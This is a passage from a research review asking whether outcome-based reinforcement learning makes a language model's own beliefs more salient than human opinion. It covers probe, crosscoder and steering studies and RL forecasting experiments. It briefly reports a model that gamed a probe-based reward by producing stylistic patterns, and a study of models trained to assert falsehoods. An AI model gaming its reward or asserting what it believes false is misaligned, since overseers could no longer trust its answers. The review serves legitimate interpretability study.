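| HeadQA | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

The largest gain outside maths was on CommonsenseQA, where GRPO raised the 4B model's score from 20.1 to 50.5 per cent. Each question has five options, so the base model was doing no better than guessing. Maths training is very unlikely to have taught the model everyday facts, so it probably became better at using facts it already had, or at answering in the required format. The 7B model could already answer most of these questions, and GRPO did not improve its score.

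To find the features responsible, Shi and colleagues took questions from the five non-maths sets that the base model got wrong and the GRPO copy got right. They kept the features that were much stronger in the GRPO copy on all five sets, leaving 50 for the 4B model and 16 for the 7B model. When they set these features to zero in the GRPO copies, accuracy on the selected questions fell by 14 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model and the question set. When they set the same features to a high value in the base models, accuracy rose by 13 to 56 points. The features had similar effects on two further question sets not used to choose them.

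The way the questions were selected makes these numbers look stronger than they are. The GRPO copies started with every selected question right and the base models with every one wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the GRPO copies' scores and raise the base models'. Making a base model choose at random among four options would raise its accuracy from 0 to 25 per cent. Some of the gains are larger than that, but the paper doesn't report a comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much disturbing any features changes the scores.

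The researchers did not isolate a truth feature. The features they found could represent, for example, a readiness to commit to one of the listed options. Informed people also agree on the answers to the maths problems, so the reward would hardly have favoured the model's beliefs over human opinion. The experiment shows that outcome training can work mostly through existing features, but it could not have shown whether such training makes the model's beliefs more salient relative to human opinion.

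*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) supports the idea of reuse with a different method. It tries to reproduce a reasoning model's performance by adding directions for particular kinds of reasoning step to the base model's activations at suitable moments. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered an average of about 76 per cent of their improvement over the base models on three sets of maths problems. It recovered far less for models that had learned by imitating another model's reasoning, and also for QwQ-32B, which was fine-tuned before reinforcement learning. Findings about models trained by reinforcement learning alone may therefore not apply to models that have had both kinds of training.

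Outcome training can add features too. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with reinforcement learning to call software tools. The paper's crosscoder reserved some features for each model and left the rest shared. The features most specific to the trained model mainly detected the template for a tool call. In a test with 40 prompts, strengthening one of these features raised the share of responses that named an available tool by 65 percentage points.

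The choice of tool seems to depend partly on features the two models share. When the researchers replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, it named an available tool in 6.8 per cent of its responses, up from none, but never produced the template. So a feature that appears only after training may represent the form of the task rather than anything the model has learned about the world.

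The count of new features could also be low because the crosscoder missed some. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several crosscoders on ten models that had each received narrow fine-tuning with a known effect. Its own method found a feature responsible for the effect in all ten models, while three older versions each found one in only four to six. Shi and colleagues' crosscoder could therefore have missed a few important new features.

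### Whether a direction stays in place

Training can change a feature's direction without removing the feature, and a frozen probe may then fail to detect it. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, measured this kind of change by comparing Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, with a public checkpoint that had gone through GRPO. The test used 400 questions, half of them maths problems that require reasoning and half questions that require recalling a fact.

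At each of the model's 28 layers, Nabi subtracted the average activation on the factual questions from the average on the reasoning questions to get a direction separating the two groups. The base and trained models' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.45. The similarity was high in the earliest layers, fell to 0.17 around layer 15, and partly recovered later. Directions from logistic regression probes gave almost the same average. A probe refitted on the trained model still separated the groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00).

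A cosine of 0.45 is an angle of about 63 degrees. Let $d$ be the difference between the trained model's two group averages, and $\theta$ the angle between the old and new directions. The averages are $\lVert d\rVert$ apart along the new direction and $\lVert d\rVert \cos\theta$ apart along the old one. A frozen probe that reads the old direction would therefore keep 45 per cent of the separation at a typical layer, but only 17 per cent at the worst one. Whether it would still classify the questions correctly also depends on how much the readings vary within each group, which the cosine doesn't measure.

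Imprecise estimates are unlikely to explain all of this change. Two different ways of finding the direction in the base model agreed with an average cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.45 between the two models. The activations also changed more broadly. At the last layer, the two models' activations on the same question had an average cosine of 0.49.

The study provides less evidence about belief. Its direction separates reasoning problems from factual ones, but a classifier using only word frequencies could do that almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.991, so the direction may reflect vocabulary. Nabi also did not train the checkpoint, and without a second copy trained on random rewards, we can't tell whether the outcomes caused the rotation.

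### Evidence in the prompt against memory

When a tool returns a result that contradicts what a model remembers, its answer may follow either one. The closest controlled evidence on how training affects which one it follows comes from Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. They found 1,089 facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could recall, then showed the model a passage asserting a false version of each fact and recorded which version it repeated. Among the responses that gave one of the two versions, 55.8 per cent followed the passage.

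None of the five forms of GRPO tested made much difference. Two of them were repeated with four random seeds each. A reward for correct answers to ordinary questions raised the rate at which the model followed the passage by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The same reward, with a prompt that stressed the evidence, raised it by 1.7 points. Both intervals included zero. The first version did raise the model's score on the rewarded task, from 0.44 to 0.56.

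Most of these rewards didn't directly favour the passage over memory. One form of GRPO did reward the passage's answer when it conflicted with memory, but it added only 0.8 points in a single run, possibly because all the sampled answers earned the same reward on about 61 per cent of the training questions, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from on those questions. Gupta and Gupta tried to fix this by first fine-tuning the model on 200 examples. The passage's answer then appeared more often in the samples, but the share of questions with identical rewards hardly changed, and GRPO added only 0.1 points. They limit their conclusion to these recipes and cite other work in which rewards aimed at the use of evidence did improve it.

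Direct preference optimization (DPO) had a much larger effect. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It raised the rate at which the model followed the passage by 9.2 points on the original facts. On a second question set, the source of its training pairs, the rate rose from 58.6 to 96.4 per cent.

Before any of this training, Gupta and Gupta estimated a direction in the starting model that separated cases where it followed the passage from cases where it relied on memory. They estimated the direction again at each checkpoint during DPO. Its cosine similarity with the original never fell below 0.968, although the model's behaviour changed greatly. Compared with using a random vector of the same size, subtracting the direction from the DPO model reduced the share of responses that followed the passage by 27.6 points, and adding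 it to the starting model raised that share by 10.9 points.

That is a clear case of training giving an existing feature more influence without changing its direction, but the training was DPO on chosen answers, not a reward for outcomes. The cosine of 0.968 therefore doesn't conflict with the 0.45 that Nabi measured after GRPO. For the GRPO models, the researchers instead disabled each of the 336 attention heads (the parts that carry information from one token to another) in turn and ranked the heads by how much the choice between passage and memory depended on them. The top eight were the same before and after GRPO, but GRPO had barely changed that choice, so there was little reason for them to differ.

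*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked models through fine-tuning, DPO and then outcome training, measuring how their reliance on a passage varied with properties such as its length and how many words it shared with the question. Outcome training mostly kept the direction of the changes from DPO. This suggests that outcome training on ordinary tasks does little to change how a model weighs supplied evidence.

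In Gupta and Gupta's test the passages were false, so a model that repeated one had either changed its belief to match or repeated the passage despite believing otherwise. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, so following the passage more often doesn't mean that the model relies more on its beliefs. An agent rewarded for trusting reliable tools could learn to do either.

### Reading whether an answer is correct

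Outcome training rewards a model for being right, so it could plausibly strengthen an internal signal of correctness. The most favourable evidence comes from a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026). It used the Countdown puzzle, in which the model must write an equation that combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Yeung and Ramaswamy took a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B already fine-tuned on the task and trained it for 100 steps with a reward based on an exact checker. Accuracy on a small test set rose from 28.6 to 53.5 per cent.

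They then fitted probes to predict whether the model's next answer would be correct, using 406 other puzzles. The table gives the probes' AUROC at three places in the model's reasoning.

| Where the probe reads | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| End of the reasoning, just before the answer | 0.904 | 0.980 |
| Confident-sounding words, such as "Perfect" or "got it" | 0.887 | 0.852 |
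| Random positions | 0.562 | 0.562 |

After training, probes detected correctness more accurately at the end of the reasoning and slightly less accurately where the model sounded confident. Averaging over positions could have hidden either change. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, the AUROC at the end of the reasoning reached 0.974 after the same kind of training. A probe fitted on one checkpoint also had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on the other at the same position, so the direction had not moved far enough to make a frozen probe useless.

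Each model wrote its own reasoning, and reinforcement learning changes how a model writes, so the rise from 0.904 to 0.980 could come from the writing rather than from a clearer feature. If the trained model usually ends a successful attempt by checking an equation and a failed one by giving up, a probe can tell them apart more easily even if the model represents correctness exactly as before. Running both models on the same written attempts would distinguish the two explanations.

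Yeung and Ramaswamy also looked for a belief that the model kept but did not express. In 490 attempts, the model wrote a correct equation and later replaced it with a wrong one. The average probe reading fell from 0.86 at the first answer to 0.15 at the last, showing no lasting signal that the first answer had been right. But the probe was trained to assess the answer the model was about to give, so the model could have separately represented whether the earlier equation was correct.

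The probe could read this signal, but the signal apparently did not influence the output. In 97 attempts, the researchers pushed the activations along the probe's direction at the end of the reasoning. Accuracy was 52 to 60 per cent, depending on the size of the push, compared with 55 to 64 per cent for random pushes and 58 per cent for no push. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model has often already written its equation by the end of the reasoning, so the push may come too late to change much.

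The probe's direction did gain influence over the model's answers when Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe's reading as the reward. After this training, pushing the model's activations along that direction raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than a random push did. Training can therefore make a signal that was merely readable affect the answers. But the training also lowered accuracy by 25 points, because the model learned to produce stylistic patterns that the probe associated with correct answers.

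In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) avoided some of the problem with changing text by planting specific errors. They took grade-school maths problems that OLMo-2-1B could solve, altered an early step in the solution, for instance by adding 3 to one of the numbers, and had the model continue. They then tested whether a probe could tell the corrupted solution from the original at a later step that used the altered number.

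They repeated this at 13 checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run, from step 200 to step 2,600. The probe's AUROC for this error stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a range no larger than the measurement uncertainty. Results for two other kinds of planted error were equally flat. Over the same checkpoints, the model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts was already 94.5 per cent at the first checkpoint and rose to 96.9 per cent.

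The method did detect change elsewhere. A probe at the final answer distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but a probe at the intermediate steps barely distinguished them. In this run, training changed the activations at the final answer more than those at the steps where the model works the answer out.

This is evidence against a general rise in how easily correctness can be read, but it doesn't refute the Countdown result. The first checkpoint came after 200 steps, twice the length of the whole Countdown run, so an early rise could have gone undetected. The gain in accuracy was also small, and noticing an arithmetic error is a different task from judging a finished answer. Given both studies, outcome training most likely improves the signal about the answer a model is about to give but leaves its ability to recognise errors in intermediate steps much the same.

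A larger study reports stronger signals of correctness in reasoning models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split long reasoning into sections that each ended in an intermediate answer, and fitted probes to predict which answers were right. On a set of competition maths problems, a probe on one 8-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.84. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, did much worse.

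Five of the study's six reasoning models, including the one in this comparison, learned by imitating the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning, but the study didn't include a version from before that training. The comparison therefore suggests that learning to reason at length makes correctness easier for the probe to detect, and that imitation is enough to produce this effect. The text itself may also help the probe, because long reasoning often includes checks that a short answer leaves out.

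The signal was partly specific to the subject. A probe fitted on grade-school maths scored 0.80 on the competition problems but only 0.56 on logic puzzles. A probe fitted on the puzzles themselves scored only 0.67 on them. A general belief feature should carry over from maths to the puzzles better than it did, unless the model had few firm beliefs about the puzzles.

Correct attempts can also resemble each other because they end in the same answer. In *Right Makes Might*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared correct attempts at the same maths problem in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning. The average cosine similarity between the attempts' final-layer activations was about 0.4 during the reasoning, 0.84 just before the answer, and over 0.9 on the answer itself. A probe tested on several attempts at one problem might therefore detect a particular answer, such as "64", instead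 of correctness. Fitting and testing the probe on different problems, as Yeung and Ramaswamy did, prevents this.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

One experiment seems at first to contradict the outcome hypothesis. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted probes to predict how hard a maths problem is. They used difficulty ratings based on how often people solved problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and how often language models solved problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and refitted the probes on a checkpoint from every step.

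The probes for human difficulty held steady or improved, while those for model difficulty got worse, by up to half in the early and middle layers. The model's accuracy on a separate maths test rose from 64.7 per cent to a peak of 76.2 per cent. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies the human signal and overwrites the model-derived one. If the same happened with beliefs, outcome training would make the human view more salient, the opposite of what the outcome hypothesis predicts.

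However, a model can represent that a problem is hard whatever it believes the answer to be, so its representation of difficulty is not a belief about the answer. The human ratings record how many people got a problem right, not which answer people favour or how hard they think the problem is, so they don't measure opinions either. A human-opinion feature would have to predict the answer most people would give, even when that answer is wrong.

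The model-derived ratings come from other language models' results on a public leaderboard, so they don't describe the trained model's own view. As the trained model improves, problems that were hard for those models may become easy for it, and representing the difference in difficulty would then be less useful. A probe for those ratings could get worse because the model's own assessment had changed.

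The two kinds of rating also cover different problems. The AMC problems are closer to the training data, which consisted of the harder problems in a collection of competition maths. The school problems are easier and more like one another. Even before training, the correlation between the probe's ranking and the ratings was 0.82 for the AMC problems and 0.45 for the school problems, where 1 is a perfect match. The change during GRPO could therefore reflect the type of problem instead of the source of the ratings. A better test would rate every problem both ways, measure the trained model's own success rate on each, and repeat the training run, which the researchers did only once for this model.

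The experiment shows that a feature matching human data can grow stronger under a reward unrelated to human approval, simply because it helps with the task. This isn't a counterexample, but the human-opinion feature could grow stronger for the same reason wherever people are usually right.

### From "my answer is correct" to "this claim is true"

The correctness probes classify a model's own work by whether it passes a check. A belief feature would have to track whether the model takes a claim to be true, whoever made the claim. If a model is confident that an incorrect equation reaches the target, a correctness probe should read low and a belief probe should read high. The two can also differ when the model judges something it did not write. Outcome training might make a model very good at detecting that its own search has succeeded without changing how it represents a claim about history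 or medicine.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) gives evidence of the first difference. It describes probes fitted on true and false statements from outside sources and then applied to the model's own answers. The probes' readings did not always match the answers' correctness, but they did predict whether the model would retract an answer. The probes were probably measuring something closer to the model's belief than to the facts.

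A researcher could use the same transfer to test outcome training by fitting one probe on the correctness of a model's own answers and another on statements from other sources, then applying both to each kind of text before and after training. If the probes improved only on the model's own answers, training would have strengthened self-checking. If they also improved on unrelated statements, a more general feature would probably have changed.

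Even that would not separate the model's beliefs from human opinion, which requires questions on which the two differ. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have followed a set of such questions through the checkpoints of an outcome-training run. Most of what such a study needs already exists, including the separate probes that Sturgeon and colleagues built for truth and for the beliefs of an era. The remaining step is to apply a pair of probes like these at each checkpoint, using disputed questions that are not in the training data.

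*Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a study of models trained to assert falsehoods, has a measure that would suit the purpose. It scores true and false versions of a fact with a truth probe and calculates the margin

$$m = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average probe score for each version and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. The study uses the margin to check how far a model still represents a fact as true after fine-tuning on the opposite claim.

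For a disagreement set, the two versions would be the claim the base model believes and the claim most people believe. If their average scores were 1.2 and 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin would be 1. If training moved the averages to 1.6 and 0.2 without changing the standard deviation, the margin would rise to 1.75. Dividing by the standard deviation matters because training can scale up all the scores, which would widen the gap between the averages without making belief stand out more. The researcher would calculate a second margin with the human-opinion probe, and would still need steering to find out whether either feature had gained influence over the answers.

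The margin could also rise because outcome training makes rewarded answers more likely. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is, instead of whether the model believes it, so this change alone could raise the scores of statements similar to those answers. The random-reward control would help show how much of the rise comes from practice at giving those answers.

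## Test on forecasts that resolve

Forecasting is the closest natural test of the outcome hypothesis because nobody knows the answer when the question is asked, human opinion is recorded as a probability, and the outcome later becomes known. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents is in effect a crowd forecast of 70%.

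Like the crowd, the model can only estimate the answer, and its estimate can be better or worse. Any disagreement between them is therefore about a probability rather than a plain yes or no.

### How the Brier score works

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast $f$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - y_i)^2$$

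Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. If an event has probability $p$, the expected score of a forecast $f$ is $(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The second term comes from chance and is the same for every forecaster. The first term is zero only when $f = p$, so a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

Suppose the crowd's forecast is 0.70, the model's is 0.55, and such events happen 55 per cent of the time. The crowd's expected Brier score is $0.55 \times 0.3^2 + 0.45 \times 0.7^2 = 0.270$, and the model's is $0.55 \times 0.45^2 + 0.45 \times 0.55^2 = 0.2475$. Lower scores are better, so a Brier reward favours the model's estimate by 0.0225 per question.

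On a single question, though, the crowd scores better whenever the event happens, which is more than half the time. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the gap exceeds two standard errors only after about 180 independent questions. If the crowd had said 0.60, that would take about 1,600 questions.

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tried to avoid this noise by rewarding closeness to the market price instead of the outcome. After training on 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched market prices better than Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But this reward favors the crowd's forecast even when the model's own is more accurate. If it used squared error, the crowd's 0.70 would score perfectly and the model's more accurate 0.55 would lose 0.0225. Levy's result shows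 that a small model can learn to agree with the crowd, which is a different skill from predicting events.

### Experiments that reward the outcome

In the basic experiment, researchers give a model a question and some news from before a chosen date, ask it for a probability, and compute the reward from what happened later. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) did this with Polymarket questions and a larger set of machine-generated ones. It tested the model on 1,265 later questions and combined seven forecasts for each. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a model only on questions generated from news articles, then tested it on 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus.

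Yes-no questions give noisy rewards because bad reasoning still has a good chance of reaching the right answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) therefore uses open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. Its model, OpenForecaster8B, gives an answer and the probability that the answer is correct.

In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic trained a model to forecast from research that a separate system had already gathered. In two later experiments, the model did its own searching during training, so the reward could also change what it looked up. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the model forecast the same event on several dates. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) hid the market price from the model.

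The table reports Brier scores unless it lists another measure. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and how often the events happened, with forecasts grouped by probability. Arrows show the change from before to after training, and a dash means the main results give no figure.

| Study | Model | Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
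| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10,000 real, about 100,000 generated | Brier | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 | 0.151 |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | About 52,000 open-ended, 2,000 yes-no | Correctness plus Brier | Better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B | Improved | – |
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | Log score | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 | – |
| Mantic | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 | Brier | 38.6 → 45.8 on Metaculus's scale, where higher is better | – | – |
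| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events, 3,965 event-date pairs | Brier | 0.731 → 0.626, summed over all options | – | Ahead of the model |
| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,113 | Brier | 0.254 after training | 0.185 → 0.128 | 0.189 |

Training improved the model's forecasts in every study, but the crowd still forecast better in all three studies that compared them. In the 2025 experiment by Turtel and colleagues, the model trailed the market by 0.064 before training and 0.039 after. Ye and colleagues used log scores to measure the gap. By that measure, the untrained model typically gave the actual outcome about 48 per cent of the probability the crowd did, and the trained model about 67 per cent.

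The model trained by Afifi and colleagues narrowly beat four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256 (lower is better). But always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25, better than any of these models. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those with market prices between 0.10 and 0.90, yet the crowd still scored 0.189. Training made the model better calibrated and much more likely to submit a forecast, but its estimates were still much less accurate than the market's.

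Ye and colleagues also tested finding evidence separately from using it. They saved the articles that the untrained and trained models had retrieved, then asked several models to forecast from each set. The trained model's articles improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's score was better by about 0.06, and with no articles it was still better by 0.035. The gain without articles comes closest to showing that the trained model made better use of information it already had, though training could also have taught it how often such events happen.

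### The standing in December 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same limitation.

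In a more direct comparison, published on 1 December 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to be significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

Market prices are harder to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 ForecastBench entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price available to them. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), the benchmark that Ye and colleagues used, all 12 models tested did worse than historical market forecasts. Many of the leading systems combine commercial models with elaborate search, so these comparisons don't measure what outcome training contributes.

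### When GRPO makes forecasts overconfident

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make the model learn the wrong probability when the outcome depends partly on chance. On a question with one right answer, the division only changes how fast the model learns.

For example, an event might have a true probability of 0.70, with half the sampled forecasts at 0.70 and half at 0.80. If the event happens, 0.80 has the better Brier score by 0.05. If it doesn't, 0.80 is worse by 0.15. On average 0.80 is worse by 0.01, so the correct forecast earns the higher expected reward. After the division, however, the better half gets +1 and the worse half −1, however large the difference was. The forecast of 0.80 gets +1 in 70 per cent of cases and −1 in 30 per cent, an average of +0.4. Training therefore makes 0.80 more likely, and by the same calculation 0.90 would average +0.4 against 0.80.

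*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) identified this problem using a log score as the reward. As a model's forecasts cluster above 0.5, its rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen than when it does. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the reward for being right. Bereket and Leskovec fix this by subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

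They tested the fix on 10,000 simulated questions with known probabilities. Standard GRPO pushed the forecasts to the lowest or highest value available, with a calibration error of 0.24. Without the division, the error was 0.002. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real CRISPR experiments. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy on the yes-no predictions hardly differed, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

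The same thing happens with news questions. When Turtel and colleagues used standard GRPO, 39.3 per cent of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9 per cent without the division. Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes, where the distortion can also shift probability from one outcome to another. In their experiments, the distortion mostly made forecasts too extreme.

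A trained model could therefore move away from the crowd on almost every question without having learned anything about the events. If its belief readings became more extreme along with its forecasts, a measurement of salience could make the belief feature seem more influential when the algorithm had only exaggerated it.

### Rewarding stated confidence

A reward for correct answers alone gives a lucky guess as much credit as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence $q$ along with its answer, and added a Brier term:

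$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model states $q = p$, where it equals $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Because this increases with $p$, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Replacing the Brier term with a log score wouldn't guarantee this. An answer with an even chance of being correct would score $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

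Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, factual questions that require combining information from several passages. Adding the Brier term cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and left accuracy almost unchanged (63.0 per cent without it, 62.1 with it). On six other question sets, the untrained model had an error of 0.40. Training on correctness alone raised it to 0.46, and adding the Brier term lowered it to 0.21.

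The expected reward of $p^2$ is small on hard questions. An answer with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average. Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained with this reward answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40 per cent of the time. When they added an extra point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the 10 per cent answer to 0.11, the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 per cent. So a reward can discourage a model from stating a belief that it holds only weakly.

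Damani and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the final layer of the model trained only on correctness. The probe could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55. The stated confidence of the model trained with the Brier term had an AUROC of 0.69. Fitting the same probe to that second model would show whether training had made correctness easier to read from the activations, or had only taught the model to assess correctness in its written reasoning.

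### Leaked answers

Waiting for events to resolve is slow, so most researchers use past questions and hide everything published after the forecast date. The answer can still reach the model in several ways.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that the outcome of a forecasting question may already be in the pretraining data. Afifi and colleagues used only questions dated after the base model's release. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3 models, which have no official cutoff date, on questions that included events from before the models' release. Some of the rewards may therefore have reinforced memory instead of forecasting, though the final test used later events.

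A forecasting question can contain its own answer. Chandak and colleagues told the model that generated their questions to leave the answer out, but more than 40 per cent of the questions they selected still included it. Training the forecasting model on 30,000 questions without removing these leaks made its forecasts worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the wording.

Search results are harder to clean, because publishers update old articles and search engines rank pages using later information. Chandak and colleagues used monthly news archives instead of live search and excluded anything from the last month before a question resolved. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed text with late dates, and had another model check each remaining result.

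Small leaks can matter when forecasters' scores are close. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a system that scored 0.108 on past questions, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers estimated that leaks affected 1.65 per cent of search results. If each question drew on ten results and the leaks were spread at random, about 15 per cent of questions would include at least one. That could easily account for the 0.003 difference in scores.

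Even the choice of questions can reveal outcomes. A question such as "Will this happen before December?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so a set of resolved questions collected in June will include too many that resolved yes. Turtel and colleagues tested only questions due to close by the time they collected the data. They also showed the model each training question only once, because it learned the answers to repeated questions.

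*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids most of these problems by training on questions that are still open and giving the reward once they resolve. No archive or search engine can contain the result of an event that hasn't happened. Forecasts improved over eight days of training.

Leakage is a particular problem for the outcome hypothesis because a person wrote the leaked answer. The model then earns its reward by repeating that person's report, which could strengthen its reliance on human text.

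### Copying the crowd, correcting it or forming a separate view

A model's Brier score can improve because the model estimates the crowd's probability better or has learned to correct the crowd's usual errors. The improvement would support the hypothesis only if it came from a view of the event that the model formed separately from its estimate of the crowd's probability.

Copying the market price can by itself greatly improve a model's forecasting score. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own models with and without the market price in their prompts. On an index where always answering 0.5 scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so a model could still have improved by learning to copy more exactly.

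A simple correction could also produce the advantage in the worked example. If events that the crowd puts at 0.70 happen only 55 per cent of the time, a model can gain the full 0.0225 by subtracting 0.15 from the crowd's probability, without any information about the individual events. General base rates also help. In Mantic's test, a forecast of 18.8 per cent for every event, the rate at which similar questions had resolved yes, would have scored 22.3, more than half the untrained model's 38.6.

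A model with its own view would distinguish between events that the crowd prices the same. Suppose half of the events priced at 0.70 really have a probability of 0.80 and the other half 0.30, so the average is still 0.55. A model that could tell the two groups apart would have an expected score of 0.185, well below the 0.2475 from a fixed correction.

Turtel and colleagues found some evidence of such information. In a simulation, their trained model bet against the market whenever the two disagreed, and made a profit of about 10 per cent. Most of the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 per cent, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. But always betting on "no" would also make a profit in a market that overrates dramatic events. The untrained model made a profit too, so training at most increased an existing advantage.

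A researcher can separate these explanations by predicting the outcomes first from the price alone, with a flexible curve that corrects any general bias, and then from the price and the model's forecast together. If including the forecast doesn't improve the predictions, the model has only copied or corrected the crowd. If including it helps more after training than before, the model has gained information that the price lacks. Adding the question's subject and the usual rate of "yes" answers to both predictions would rule out base rates as the source of the improvement.

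Withholding the price during training and testing removes the easiest way to copy the crowd's forecast. Afifi and colleagues found that withholding it worsened the Brier score by 0.055 to 0.075 for the frontier models, and by about 0.04 for their own model both before and after training. Training on outcomes therefore barely changed how much their model gained from seeing the crowd's answer. Even without the price, a model can still estimate what the crowd thinks from news articles that quote experts and polls.

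Changing the market price tests more directly how much the model relies on it. Before and after training, the researcher shows the model the same question and evidence with the price raised or lowered by 20 points. If the forecast moves by 15 points before training and 5 after, the trained model relies less on the crowd. Some movement is reasonable because a market price is good evidence, so the difference between the two movements matters more than the size of either.

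One of Afifi and colleagues' example runs shows why a good score is weak evidence of a sound belief. The question, dated June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The trained model misunderstood the situation. It searched for positions from the 2024 campaign and listed what Trump might do "if elected 2024" among its uncertainties. Its forecast of 0.20 still scored well because the meeting didn't happen.

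The last step is to look for the crowd's estimate inside the model. With the market price hidden from the model, the researcher fits one probe to that price and another to the base model's own forecast, using questions on which the two are uncorrelated. The researcher then steers the model along the direction each probe finds, the first for the crowd's estimate and the second for the model's own belief. If training has taught the model to copy or correct the crowd, steering along the crowd direction should move the forecast at least as far as it did before training. If the model's own belief has become more salient, the effect of steering along the crowd direction should shrink relative to the effect of steering along the belief direction.

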